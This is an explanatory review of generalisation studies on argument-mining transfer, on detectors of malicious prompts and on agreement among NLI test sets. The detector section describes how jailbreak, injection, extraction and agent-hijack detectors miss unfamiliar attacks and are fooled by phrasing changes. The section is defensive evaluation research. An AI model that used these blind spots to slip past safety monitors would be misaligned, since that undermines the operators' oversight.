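Feger and colleagues drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each remaining dataset. They used 1,020 of these 1,700 sentences for training, 340 for choosing settings and 340 for testing. Because both labels are equally common, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5 on every dataset, which avoids one of the problems with BOSS.

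Scores on balanced tests don't reflect how rare arguments can be. In CE, a set of Wikipedia sentences, only 1,546 of 86,963 are arguments. Suppose a detector catches 85% of arguments and wrongly flags 15% of other sentences. Its macro F1 would be 0.85 on a balanced test, but only 9% of the sentences it flagged in the whole of CE would be arguments.

### Reading the matrix

A pairwise transfer matrix has one row for each training dataset and one column for each test dataset. The 17 diagonal cells are in-distribution results, and the other 272 are transfers to a different dataset. Feger and colleagues filled in the matrix for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, a model with extra training meant to help it recognise the components of arguments. All four models are now out of date. The table shows part of the matrix, with the best model's macro F1 in each cell.

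| Trained on | ABSTRCT | SCIARK | USELEC | FINARG | AEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | **0.89** | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| SCIARK (scientific literature) | 0.82 | **0.83** | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| USELEC (US presidential debates) | 0.70 | 0.67 | **0.74** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| FINARG (company earnings calls) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | **0.68** | 0.61 |
| AEC (online debates) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.56 | **0.96** |

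The mean on the full diagonal is 0.79. Feger and colleagues report that 97% of transfers score below that mean, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5.

The 97% figure exaggerates the problem, because some datasets are hard even for models trained on them. On eight of the 17 datasets, the model trained on that same dataset scores below 0.79. Even if all 128 transfers to these eight datasets matched those scores, most would still count as failures. For example, a model trained on presidential debates scores 0.68 on earnings calls, the same as a model trained on earnings calls.

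Comparing scores down each column, as in the target drop described earlier, avoids this problem. The average transfer score is 0.62, about 0.17 below the diagonal score for the same test set. This is still a large loss, and it would probably be larger for a user with only unlabelled text. Feger and colleagues used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose each model's training settings, and each cell shows the score of the best of the four models, which such a user could not identify.

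A few datasets also account for many of the extreme results. Of the 20 transfers printed as below 0.5, 11 come from models trained on AEC. Of the eight that reach 0.80, seven are WRAP's results on TACO, a set of tweets. WRAP's extra training used altered copies of TACO's tweets, grouped by label, according to *The Limits of Progress* (Feger, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. So those seven results aren't evidence of transfer to unfamiliar data. The eighth is from SCIARK to ABSTRCT, which both contain scientific writing.

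### Training on the other sixteen

Feger and colleagues also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test. Average scores ranged from 0.63 for DistilBERT to 0.66 for WRAP. The averages over the matrix were lower, at 0.56 to 0.61, even though they include the easier diagonal, where a model is tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

Feger and colleagues conclude that joint training improves generalisation. But pooling 16 datasets also gives the model about 16 times as many training sentences, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more data. Drawing 1,020 sentences in total from the 16 datasets would give a fairer comparison.

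On 16 of the 17 test sets, the best model trained on a single dataset scored higher than every model trained on the pool, and on the other it tied with the best pooled model. On ARGUMINSCI, a set of computer-graphics papers, training on medical abstracts alone gave 0.77, while the best pooled model scored 0.59. However, finding the best source required the test labels, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. Pooling is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which source to use, but some of the added datasets may lower performance.

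Results varied widely between test sets. The best pooled model came within 0.02 of the diagonal score on FINARG but fell short by 0.25 on ARGUMINSCI, 0.24 on AFS (online debates) and 0.39 on AEC. The last three datasets account for more than 40% of the total shortfall.

### Removing half of each sentence

To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues removed function words such as "the" and "against", discourse markers such as "therefore", and punctuation. This deleted about half of each sentence. For example, "Should governments spend more money on improving roads and highways?" became "governments spend money improving roads highways". They reasoned that the deleted parts hold an argument together, while the remaining words mostly show its subject. If a model scores as well without the deleted parts, it may be using the subject as a shortcut.

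There was reason to suspect this, because arguments and non-arguments had similar sentence structures but shared on average only 19% of their content words. That figure needs a baseline, though, because two random samples of sentences can also contain many rare words that they don't share.

The table gives the average macro F1 before and after the removal.

| Model | Matrix, full text | Matrix, content words | Other 16 datasets, full text | Other 16 datasets, content words |
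|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The standard models' matrix scores barely changed, but most were already close to 0.5 and had little room to fall. On the diagonal, where the models had learned more, the best score dropped by an average of 0.07, to 0.73, keeping about three-quarters of its margin over chance. Content words alone are evidently enough for most of the models' performance, though the deleted words also contributed.

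This doesn't establish that the models relied on the topic. If Feger and colleagues retrained the models on the shortened sentences, the scores measure how well content words can predict the labels. A model trained on full sentences might still have used "because" and "therefore". The deletion also leaves in content words such as "harmful", "unfair" and "proves", which are better evidence that someone is arguing than of what the topic is. The case for a topic shortcut would be much stronger if scores collapsed when only the topic-specific words were replaced and the function words were kept.

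### AEC and its five markers

AEC contains 5,375 sentences from an online debate site. Feger and colleagues say its labels are based on five surface markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". BERT scored 0.96 on it, the highest score in the matrix. When they removed function words and discourse markers, the best score fell to 0.59, which shows that models can learn to use function words when the labels depend on them.

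That knowledge is of little use on other datasets. Models trained on AEC scored between 0.36 and 0.56 on the other 16 datasets, and models trained on those datasets scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on AEC. A model that follows the five markers would call "Zoos should close because they harm animals" a non-argument, since it contains none of them, and would call "But the museum opens at nine" an argument.

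In the first example, the model misses an obvious argument, but it correctly applies the rule in its training data. The markers are a shortcut if the task is to recognise arguments in general, but they are the rule if the task is to reproduce AEC's labels. Results on AEC are therefore good evidence that BERT learned the dataset, but they don't do much to show that it couldn't learn to recognise arguments, since fitting these labels didn't require that.

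### How much do the definitions differ?

AEC is an extreme case, but the other datasets also define arguments differently. In ACQUA, arguments are comparisons, such as a preference for one programming language over another. WEBIS takes its labels from the sections of a debate website, so sentences in an introduction are non-arguments and those listed for or against a proposal are arguments. UKP requires evidence or reasoning for or against a topic. "Zoos should close" gives no reason, so it wouldn't be an argument in UKP, but it could be one in a dataset that labels any stance as a claim.

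Eleven of the 17 datasets base their labels on claims. In the matrix, transfers between two of these datasets average 0.65, only slightly above the 0.61 average for all other transfers. The difference may be so small because some of the datasets treat a claim as a stance and others as a conclusion.

Feger and colleagues acknowledge that definitions limit generalisation, though they see a shared understanding of arguments behind them. As evidence that the definitions differ in practice, they note that misclassified arguments made up 22% of all test sentences, while misclassified non-arguments made up 13%. But a model that tends to label unfamiliar text as non-argument would make the same kind of error, so this pattern can't show how much of the loss comes from definitions.

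The first half of the subtitle is well supported, because performance depended heavily on which dataset a model was trained on. The second half assumes that the datasets share a concept of an argument that the models failed to learn, but the 17 sets of labels only partly share one. In the thesis, Feger calls it misguided to expect such models to match human reasoning when they receive sentences without the surrounding text or the annotation guidelines.

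### Giving language models the guidelines

Later studies have applied large language models to argument mining. In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) converted 19 datasets to one format and improved Llama 3.1 8B on every task by fine-tuning it. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested five model families on 46 tasks from 33 datasets. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that GPT models outperformed Llama and DeepSeek on two datasets.

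The most direct follow-up is a competition, Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026*. The organisers supplied ten of the 17 datasets, along with source texts and annotation guidelines where available. The main test used 340 tweets from TACO, each labelled separately under the guidelines of TACO, PE (persuasive essays) and USELEC, so that the definition changes while the text stays the same. The table shows macro F1 for three entries.

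| Test | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Prompted GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE's essays | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Tweets, PE guideline | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| USELEC's debates | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, USELEC guideline | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tweets, TACO guideline | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Mistral's score fell by 0.17 when the text changed from essays to tweets under PE's guideline, and by 0.11 when it changed from debates to tweets under USELEC's. On the same tweets, it scored another 0.11 to 0.14 lower under the guideline from TACO, which wasn't among the ten training datasets. RoBERTa's losses were smaller but followed the same pattern. New text and new guidelines both seem to lower these two systems' scores. The estimates are rough, since 340 tweets leave a margin of error of about 0.05 on each score, and the new annotators may not have applied the guidelines exactly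 as the original ones did.

GPT-5.2's average rose from 0.73 on the ten established datasets to 0.80 on the three sets of tweet labels, while Mistral's fell from 0.81 to 0.59. Touché released the tweet labels in May 2026, when GPT-5.2 was already in use, so the model can't have memorised them. GPT-5.2's lower score on PE's own essays may mean that the original annotators followed conventions that aren't in the written guideline but that fine-tuned models learn from examples.

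The GPT-5.2 system also scored 0.91 on AEC, far above the 0.57 that the earlier models reached after training on the other datasets. Unlike those models, it had access to material about AEC itself. Its worst result, 0.48, was on FINARG, for which the organisers' sample entry lists no annotation guideline. FINARG is hard for fine-tuned models too, so the missing guideline may only partly explain the low score. Running the same system on the same sentences with and without each guideline would show how much the guidelines help.

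## Malicious-prompt detectors: testing on a dataset never seen in training

Companies that run language models often screen incoming text with a second program that flags malicious prompts. Research teams usually train these detectors on a mixture of public datasets and test them on other prompts from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, examines how much this kind of testing overstates performance on new sources. It pools about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets.

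The main detector runs each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and reads its activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. A classifier, the only part that is trained, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

### Holding out prompts or whole datasets

Fomin mainly reports AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't require a threshold above which a prompt counts as malicious.

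Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into random fifths and tests on each in turn. Each fifth contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so the test prompts come from datasets the classifier also saw in training. For leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin merged one very small dataset into another and trained 17 classifiers, each with one dataset omitted. He then computed a single AUC from their pooled scores on the omitted datasets.

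| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The printed AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5. With Llama, the detector misranks about 4 in every 1,000 malicious-harmless pairs under cross-validation and 88 under leave-one-dataset-out testing.

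Both methods score the same prompts, so the gap can't come from a harder test set. Six of the datasets also have official test portions, which allow a similar accuracy comparison for each.

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
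| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so the smallest gaps are uncertain. The comparison still helps explain Deepset's low held-out accuracy of 77.7%. Training on Deepset raises accuracy by only 2.5 points, so most of the errors must come from something other than an unfamiliar source, such as hard prompts or doubtful labels.

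### When the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven is enough to know the label. Based on the sizes and label shares that Fomin lists, a program that could identify every prompt's dataset, and scored the prompt only by that dataset's share of malicious prompts, would get about 90% of the labels right. Its AUC would be about 0.97, well above the real detector's 0.912 on held-out datasets.

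The source datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time using features derived from Llama's activations, and 89.1% using the activations themselves. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. These results show that the detector could have used the shortcut, but not that it did. Datasets about different subjects should be easy to distinguish, and some of their differences are relevant to detecting malicious prompts.

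The choice of datasets can create a misleading pattern. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails from Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, when Enron was included in the training data and 17.4% when it was held out. Two other datasets in the suite contain emails with malicious instructions and few or no harmless ones. Without Enron, nearly every email in the training data is malicious, so a detector can fit that data well by treating email format as a warning sign. Some of the increase in false alarms probably comes from this gap in the suite, and another source of harmless email might have prevented it.

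As a check, Fomin looked only at datasets that contain both labels. Across five of them, the average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out was 12.5 points. The sixth, BIPIA, is 95.3% malicious, and including it raises the reported average to 41.1 points. That average can't be the main detector's, because none of its six gaps was that large. It got 63.1% of BIPIA right when that dataset was held out, so its gap there was at most 36.9 points, and its largest gap on the other five was 22.2.

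The 12.5-point gap shows that the problem also occurs on mixed datasets. Single-label datasets could still be a cause, because the detector tested on a mixed dataset was trained on eleven of them. A stronger check would use only mixed datasets for both training and testing.

### Coefficient retention

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. Coefficient retention measures how well a feature's weight survives the removal of a dataset:

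r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal reduces the weight most. If a feature has a weight of 0.8, which stays between 0.7 and 0.8 for most removals but falls to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating one label to indicating the other.

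Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention even when it correctly recognises an attack. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, and the suite has hardly any other examples of this kind. A feature that correctly recognises such attempts would lose most of its weight if the classifier were trained without Mosscap, because it would rarely help classify the remaining data. Retention can't distinguish this feature from one that merely recognises Mosscap's formatting. Two independently made datasets for each kind of attack would help.

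Removing all 14 shortcut features barely changed the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features compensated, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. As with the word-removal test in argument mining, a classifier can do well without certain cues even if it normally uses them.

### Remedies

Fomin tried seven ways of making the detector less dependent on its training datasets, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets, in percentage points.

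| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but more mildly | −0.5 |
| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the shortcut features | +0.7 |

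None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, though Fomin notes that the search for good settings wasn't exhaustive. The most informative was the second, which removed the directions that identify the dataset. Its effects ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the dataset-identifying directions must also contain information about whether a prompt is malicious. Some overlap is unavoidable in this suite. If one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of an attack, recognising the attack is almost the same as recognising the dataset.

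A later method, from *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), adds a short instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify the prompt, then reads the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on a Qwen model that already scored highly. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved AUC nearly as much as naming the real classes.

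### Is the gap really due to unfamiliar prompts?

Pooling the scores of 17 classifiers creates a problem, because the same score may mean different things from different classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives two malicious prompts 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.6. A second classifier, tested on another dataset, gives its malicious prompts 0.4 and 0.3 and its harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Each classifier ranks its own prompts perfectly, so each has an AUC of 1. But in the pooled list, the second classifier's malicious prompts rank below the first one's harmless prompts. This puts four of the 16 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC to 0.75.

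Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show the same effect with real data. Their four classifiers had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. They recommend calculating AUC for each part and averaging the results.

Pooling should do little harm in Fomin's cross-validation, where all five classifiers learn from almost the same mixture. It can do much more harm in leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the training data changes substantially each time. The best threshold ranges from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, which suggests that scores shift between datasets. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from inconsistent score scales rather than worse ranking.

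Mismatched score scales can't explain everything, because AUC within a single mixed dataset doesn't depend on scales matching across classifiers, and it still ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA. The eleven single-label datasets have no AUC of their own, so David and Fomin compare each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts. Before they added the instruction, the Llama detector's AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 on nine datasets, averaging 0.90. This comparison shows which datasets are hard, but it still uses scores from different classifiers, and David and Fomin advise relying more on differences between methods than on the AUCs themselves.

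Leaving out a single-label dataset also changes the label frequencies in training. About 41% of the training prompts are malicious without Mosscap, compared with about 52% without Dolly, a harmless dataset of similar size. An unsure classifier tends to give scores close to the training average, so held-out malicious prompts would get lower scores and held-out harmless prompts higher ones. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that this effect can push AUC below 0.5 on random data when researchers leave out one example at a time. Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in training, which should prevent most of this effect.

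Differences in labelling are harder to rule out. "Malicious" in this suite covers requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, instructions hidden in documents, and attempts to extract secrets. Existing detectors treat these as different problems. In Fomin's comparison, LlamaGuard flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 15.2% of extraction attempts, whereas PromptGuard 2 flagged 36.7% of harmful requests and 100% of extraction attempts. Datasets made for different purposes could therefore define "malicious" differently.

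Accuracy on the two datasets of harmful requests averaged 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were held out, which removed the whole category from training. A classifier that has seen no harmful requests labelled malicious has had little chance to learn that they count as malicious. Relabelling a sample of every dataset under one guideline would show how much of the gap comes from differences in labelling.

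### What other tests of detectors add

Changing the prompts themselves gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested similar detectors, which scored above 98% on familiar datasets but flagged only 0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was left out of training. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar. The detectors classified only 8% to 37% of these edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the edited prompts from two datasets, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The detectors had evidently learned to treat certain ways of phrasing a request as malicious.

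The form of the training examples seems to matter more than their content. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 published detectors, each at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, which tests AI agents that use software tools. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not on the attacks in the test. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts used in a third test, but as short prompts rather than inside a tool's output. It caught 52.1% of the attacks whose wording it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so knowing the wording didn't help it when the format was unfamiliar.

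Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that identify attacks from records of agents' actions. Detectors trained on one benchmark, AgentDrift, ranked AgentDojo's records no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when both trained and tested on AgentDojo, so the records weren't too hard to classify. But the benchmarks' labels also differ, since AgentDrift counts partial hijacks as positive while AgentDojo requires the attacker to have achieved the goal.

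The test is easier when only the attacks are of a kind not seen in training. A detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data and raised no false alarms. But its harmless test prompts came from the same pool as its harmless training prompts, so a program could get a perfect score by recognising that pool and flagging everything else.

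New harmless text can be as troublesome for detectors as new attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts from its own dataset but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from outside sources. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but many remained on the outside ones. The test sets were deliberately filled with difficult cases, so the false-alarm rates are higher than an ordinary user would see.

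A detector may have a high AUC on a new dataset and still miss most malicious prompts at a usable threshold. In David and Fomin's tests, the Gemma detector without the added instruction had an AUC of 0.96 on WildJailbreak, but it caught only 7.8% of malicious prompts at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds, many of which would block far too many ordinary users.

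A detector's threshold may not transfer to a new dataset. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three published detectors on one dataset and kept them fixed on others. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a curated dataset to choose thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it monitored. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead brought the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but the detectors then missed most attacks of some kinds.

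## Eight inference test sets: does success on one carry over to another?

A detector of malicious prompts can catch nearly every attack in one unfamiliar dataset and miss most attacks in another. A suite's average is easier to interpret if models that do well on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test set also tend to do well on the others. This could happen because models that are better on familiar text are better on all text. It could also happen because some models have learned the task in a way that still works on text from a new source. Only the second explanation would make one OOD test a useful guide to another.

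### Predicting OOD scores from ID scores

Research on image recognition suggests that ID accuracy alone predicts OOD accuracy well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted their ID accuracy against their OOD accuracy. For most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and a newly collected imitation of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models.

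The line is straight only after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If a new test set lowers every model's score by one unit on this scale, a model at 97.7% falls 13.6 percentage points to 84.1%, while a model at 84.1% falls 34.1 points to 50%, although both follow the same line.

The pattern has exceptions. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

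Where a line fits well, researchers can ask whether a model does better than the line predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Here β is the OOD accuracy of ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. In their example, model A scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose β is 68% for A and 79% for B. A's effective robustness is then +7 points and B's is −3, even though B is slightly more accurate on the new data. A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues recommend also checking the change in OOD accuracy.

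In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to text. They tested over 350 models, using SQuAD as the ID dataset and the average score on 15 others, from SQuAD Shifts and MRQA, as the OOD score. Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend regardless of architecture. Models trained with FreeLB, the most successful of the five robustness methods in BOSS, did not score above that trend.

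Prompted models, which saw few or no SQuAD examples, did lie above the trend. The best of them scored more than 10 points below the leading model on SQuAD but roughly matched its OOD average. Like GPT-3.5 on GLUE-X, they may have dropped less on new text because they had learned fewer of the training data's conventions. In line with this, GPT models became less robust by this measure as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

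An average over 15 test sets can follow a neat trend even when the individual sets don't, however.

### Lines, bends and a V

Yuan and colleagues examined each pair of datasets in BOSS separately. They produced weaker and stronger models by varying model size, the number of training steps and examples, and the share of weights they trained, and found three patterns.

For sentiment, entity recognition and most of toxicity detection, OOD scores rose in a straight line with ID scores, but more slowly, so better models had larger gaps between the two. For question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts early in training and more of the real task later. NLI mostly gave a V shape, in which OOD scores fell as ID scores improved, then recovered. They suggest that models of middling ability get better at a distracting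 task, such as spotting shared words, before they learn to ignore it.

The evidence for the V is weaker than it looks. In the main example, from MNLI to ANLI, the vertical axis runs only from 28% to 38%. ANLI has three labels, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy, and the whole V lies within about five points of that. A model could produce much of the V by shifting its preference from one label to another.

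ANLI's construction may matter too, since people wrote its examples to fool particular models. Taori and colleagues tested models on an image set filtered in a similar way, to keep only pictures that one model got wrong. They found a sharp bend in accuracy, with weaker models staying near chance and stronger ones improving rapidly.

One pair in BOSS fits none of the three patterns. Accuracy on AdvCivil fell steadily as accuracy on Civil Comments rose, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to growing reliance on shortcuts that the attacks remove. A simpler explanation is label frequency. Civil Comments seems to be mostly benign and AdvCivil mostly toxic, so a model could gain accuracy on the first and lose it on the second merely by answering "benign" more often. The plotted scores are consistent with this, since they range roughly from those of a model that always answers "toxic" to those of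 one that always answers "benign".

Real trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy do seem to occur. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found one in Wild-Time's task of classifying research papers by title, where ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training. They also found inverse patterns in another team's published results on three NLI benchmarks. This can happen when a feature that helps on the ID data is misleading on the OOD data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises.

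### Taking the ID score out of the comparison

If ID ability drives all OOD scores, any two outside test sets will appear to agree. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, wanted to know how much agreement remains without it. They saved scores at many checkpoints, or stages, of a fine-tuning run and computed partial correlations:

1. At each checkpoint, record the ID accuracy, s_ind, and the accuracy on every outside test set, s_ood.
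2. For each outside set, fit a curve f that predicts s_ood from s_ind.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, e = s_ood − f(s_ind).
4. For each pair of outside sets, calculate the correlation between their residuals.

A residual is much like effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of many different models. This keeps the model's size and pretraining fixed.

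In an invented run with four checkpoints and two outside test sets, A and B, the best-fitting lines are f(s) = s − 10 for A and f(s) = 0.5s + 25 for B.

| ID score | A, actual | A, predicted | A, residual | B, actual | B, predicted | B, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 63 | 60 | +3 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
| 90 | 82 | 80 | +2 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

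The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.91. Multiplying the residuals row by row gives −2, −6, +6 and +2, which add up to zero, so the partial correlation is 0. Both scores rise because the model is learning the task, but doing unusually well on A does not predict doing unusually well on B. If the scores on B were 53, 62, 67 and 68, the raw correlation would still be 0.87, but the partial correlation would be −1.

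Success on one test set can therefore carry over to another even when the partial correlation is zero. If the curve fits well, a zero correlation means that the ID score already accounts for whatever carries over.

### What happened on the seven outside sets

Boglioni and colleagues used four sizes of OPT, a 2022 model family from Meta, and three sizes of OLMo2, a 2024 family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both families are well behind current models. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested it on seven other datasets, then repeated this with 64 and 32 examples. They removed neutral pairs, so the model only had to answer "yes" (entailment) or "no", and chance accuracy was 50%.

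The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, at the checkpoint with the best ID score.

| Test set | Contents | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General entailment | 70.7 | 70.9 |
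| HANS | Pairs that catch reliance on word overlap | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Pairs meant to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase pairs with rearranged words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B got 86.0% on MNLI but was at chance on PAWS. Anyone who had tested it only on MNLI would have thought it generalised well. It leads the other model by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 or more on WNLI and PAWS.

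The partial correlations showed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and they did not differ much overall between training on MNLI and on SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two test sets depends on the model and its training data as well as on the sets themselves.

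Across the seven finished models trained on SNLI, the published scores on MNLI and RTE have a correlation of 0.97, while those on MNLI and PAWS have a correlation of −0.11. The correlation between WNLI and PAWS scores is 0.93, mostly because OLMo2 does better than OPT on both. Seven models from two families are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate why Boglioni and colleagues preferred to compare checkpoints within a model.

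### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The lack of a pattern could reflect real differences between the test sets, but it could also come from noise, since each model had only three runs. When OLMo2-32B was trained on MNLI, its SNLI accuracy averaged 81.8% with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Two runs at about 96% and one at about 53% would give those figures, which suggests that one run barely transferred to SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues fitted each curve to all three runs together, so a single odd run could strongly affect a correlation.

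McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on one type of HANS example, in which subject and object are swapped, ranged from 0% to 66.2%. To account for such variation between runs, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used ten different samples of training examples. Boglioni and colleagues largely followed that paper's setup.

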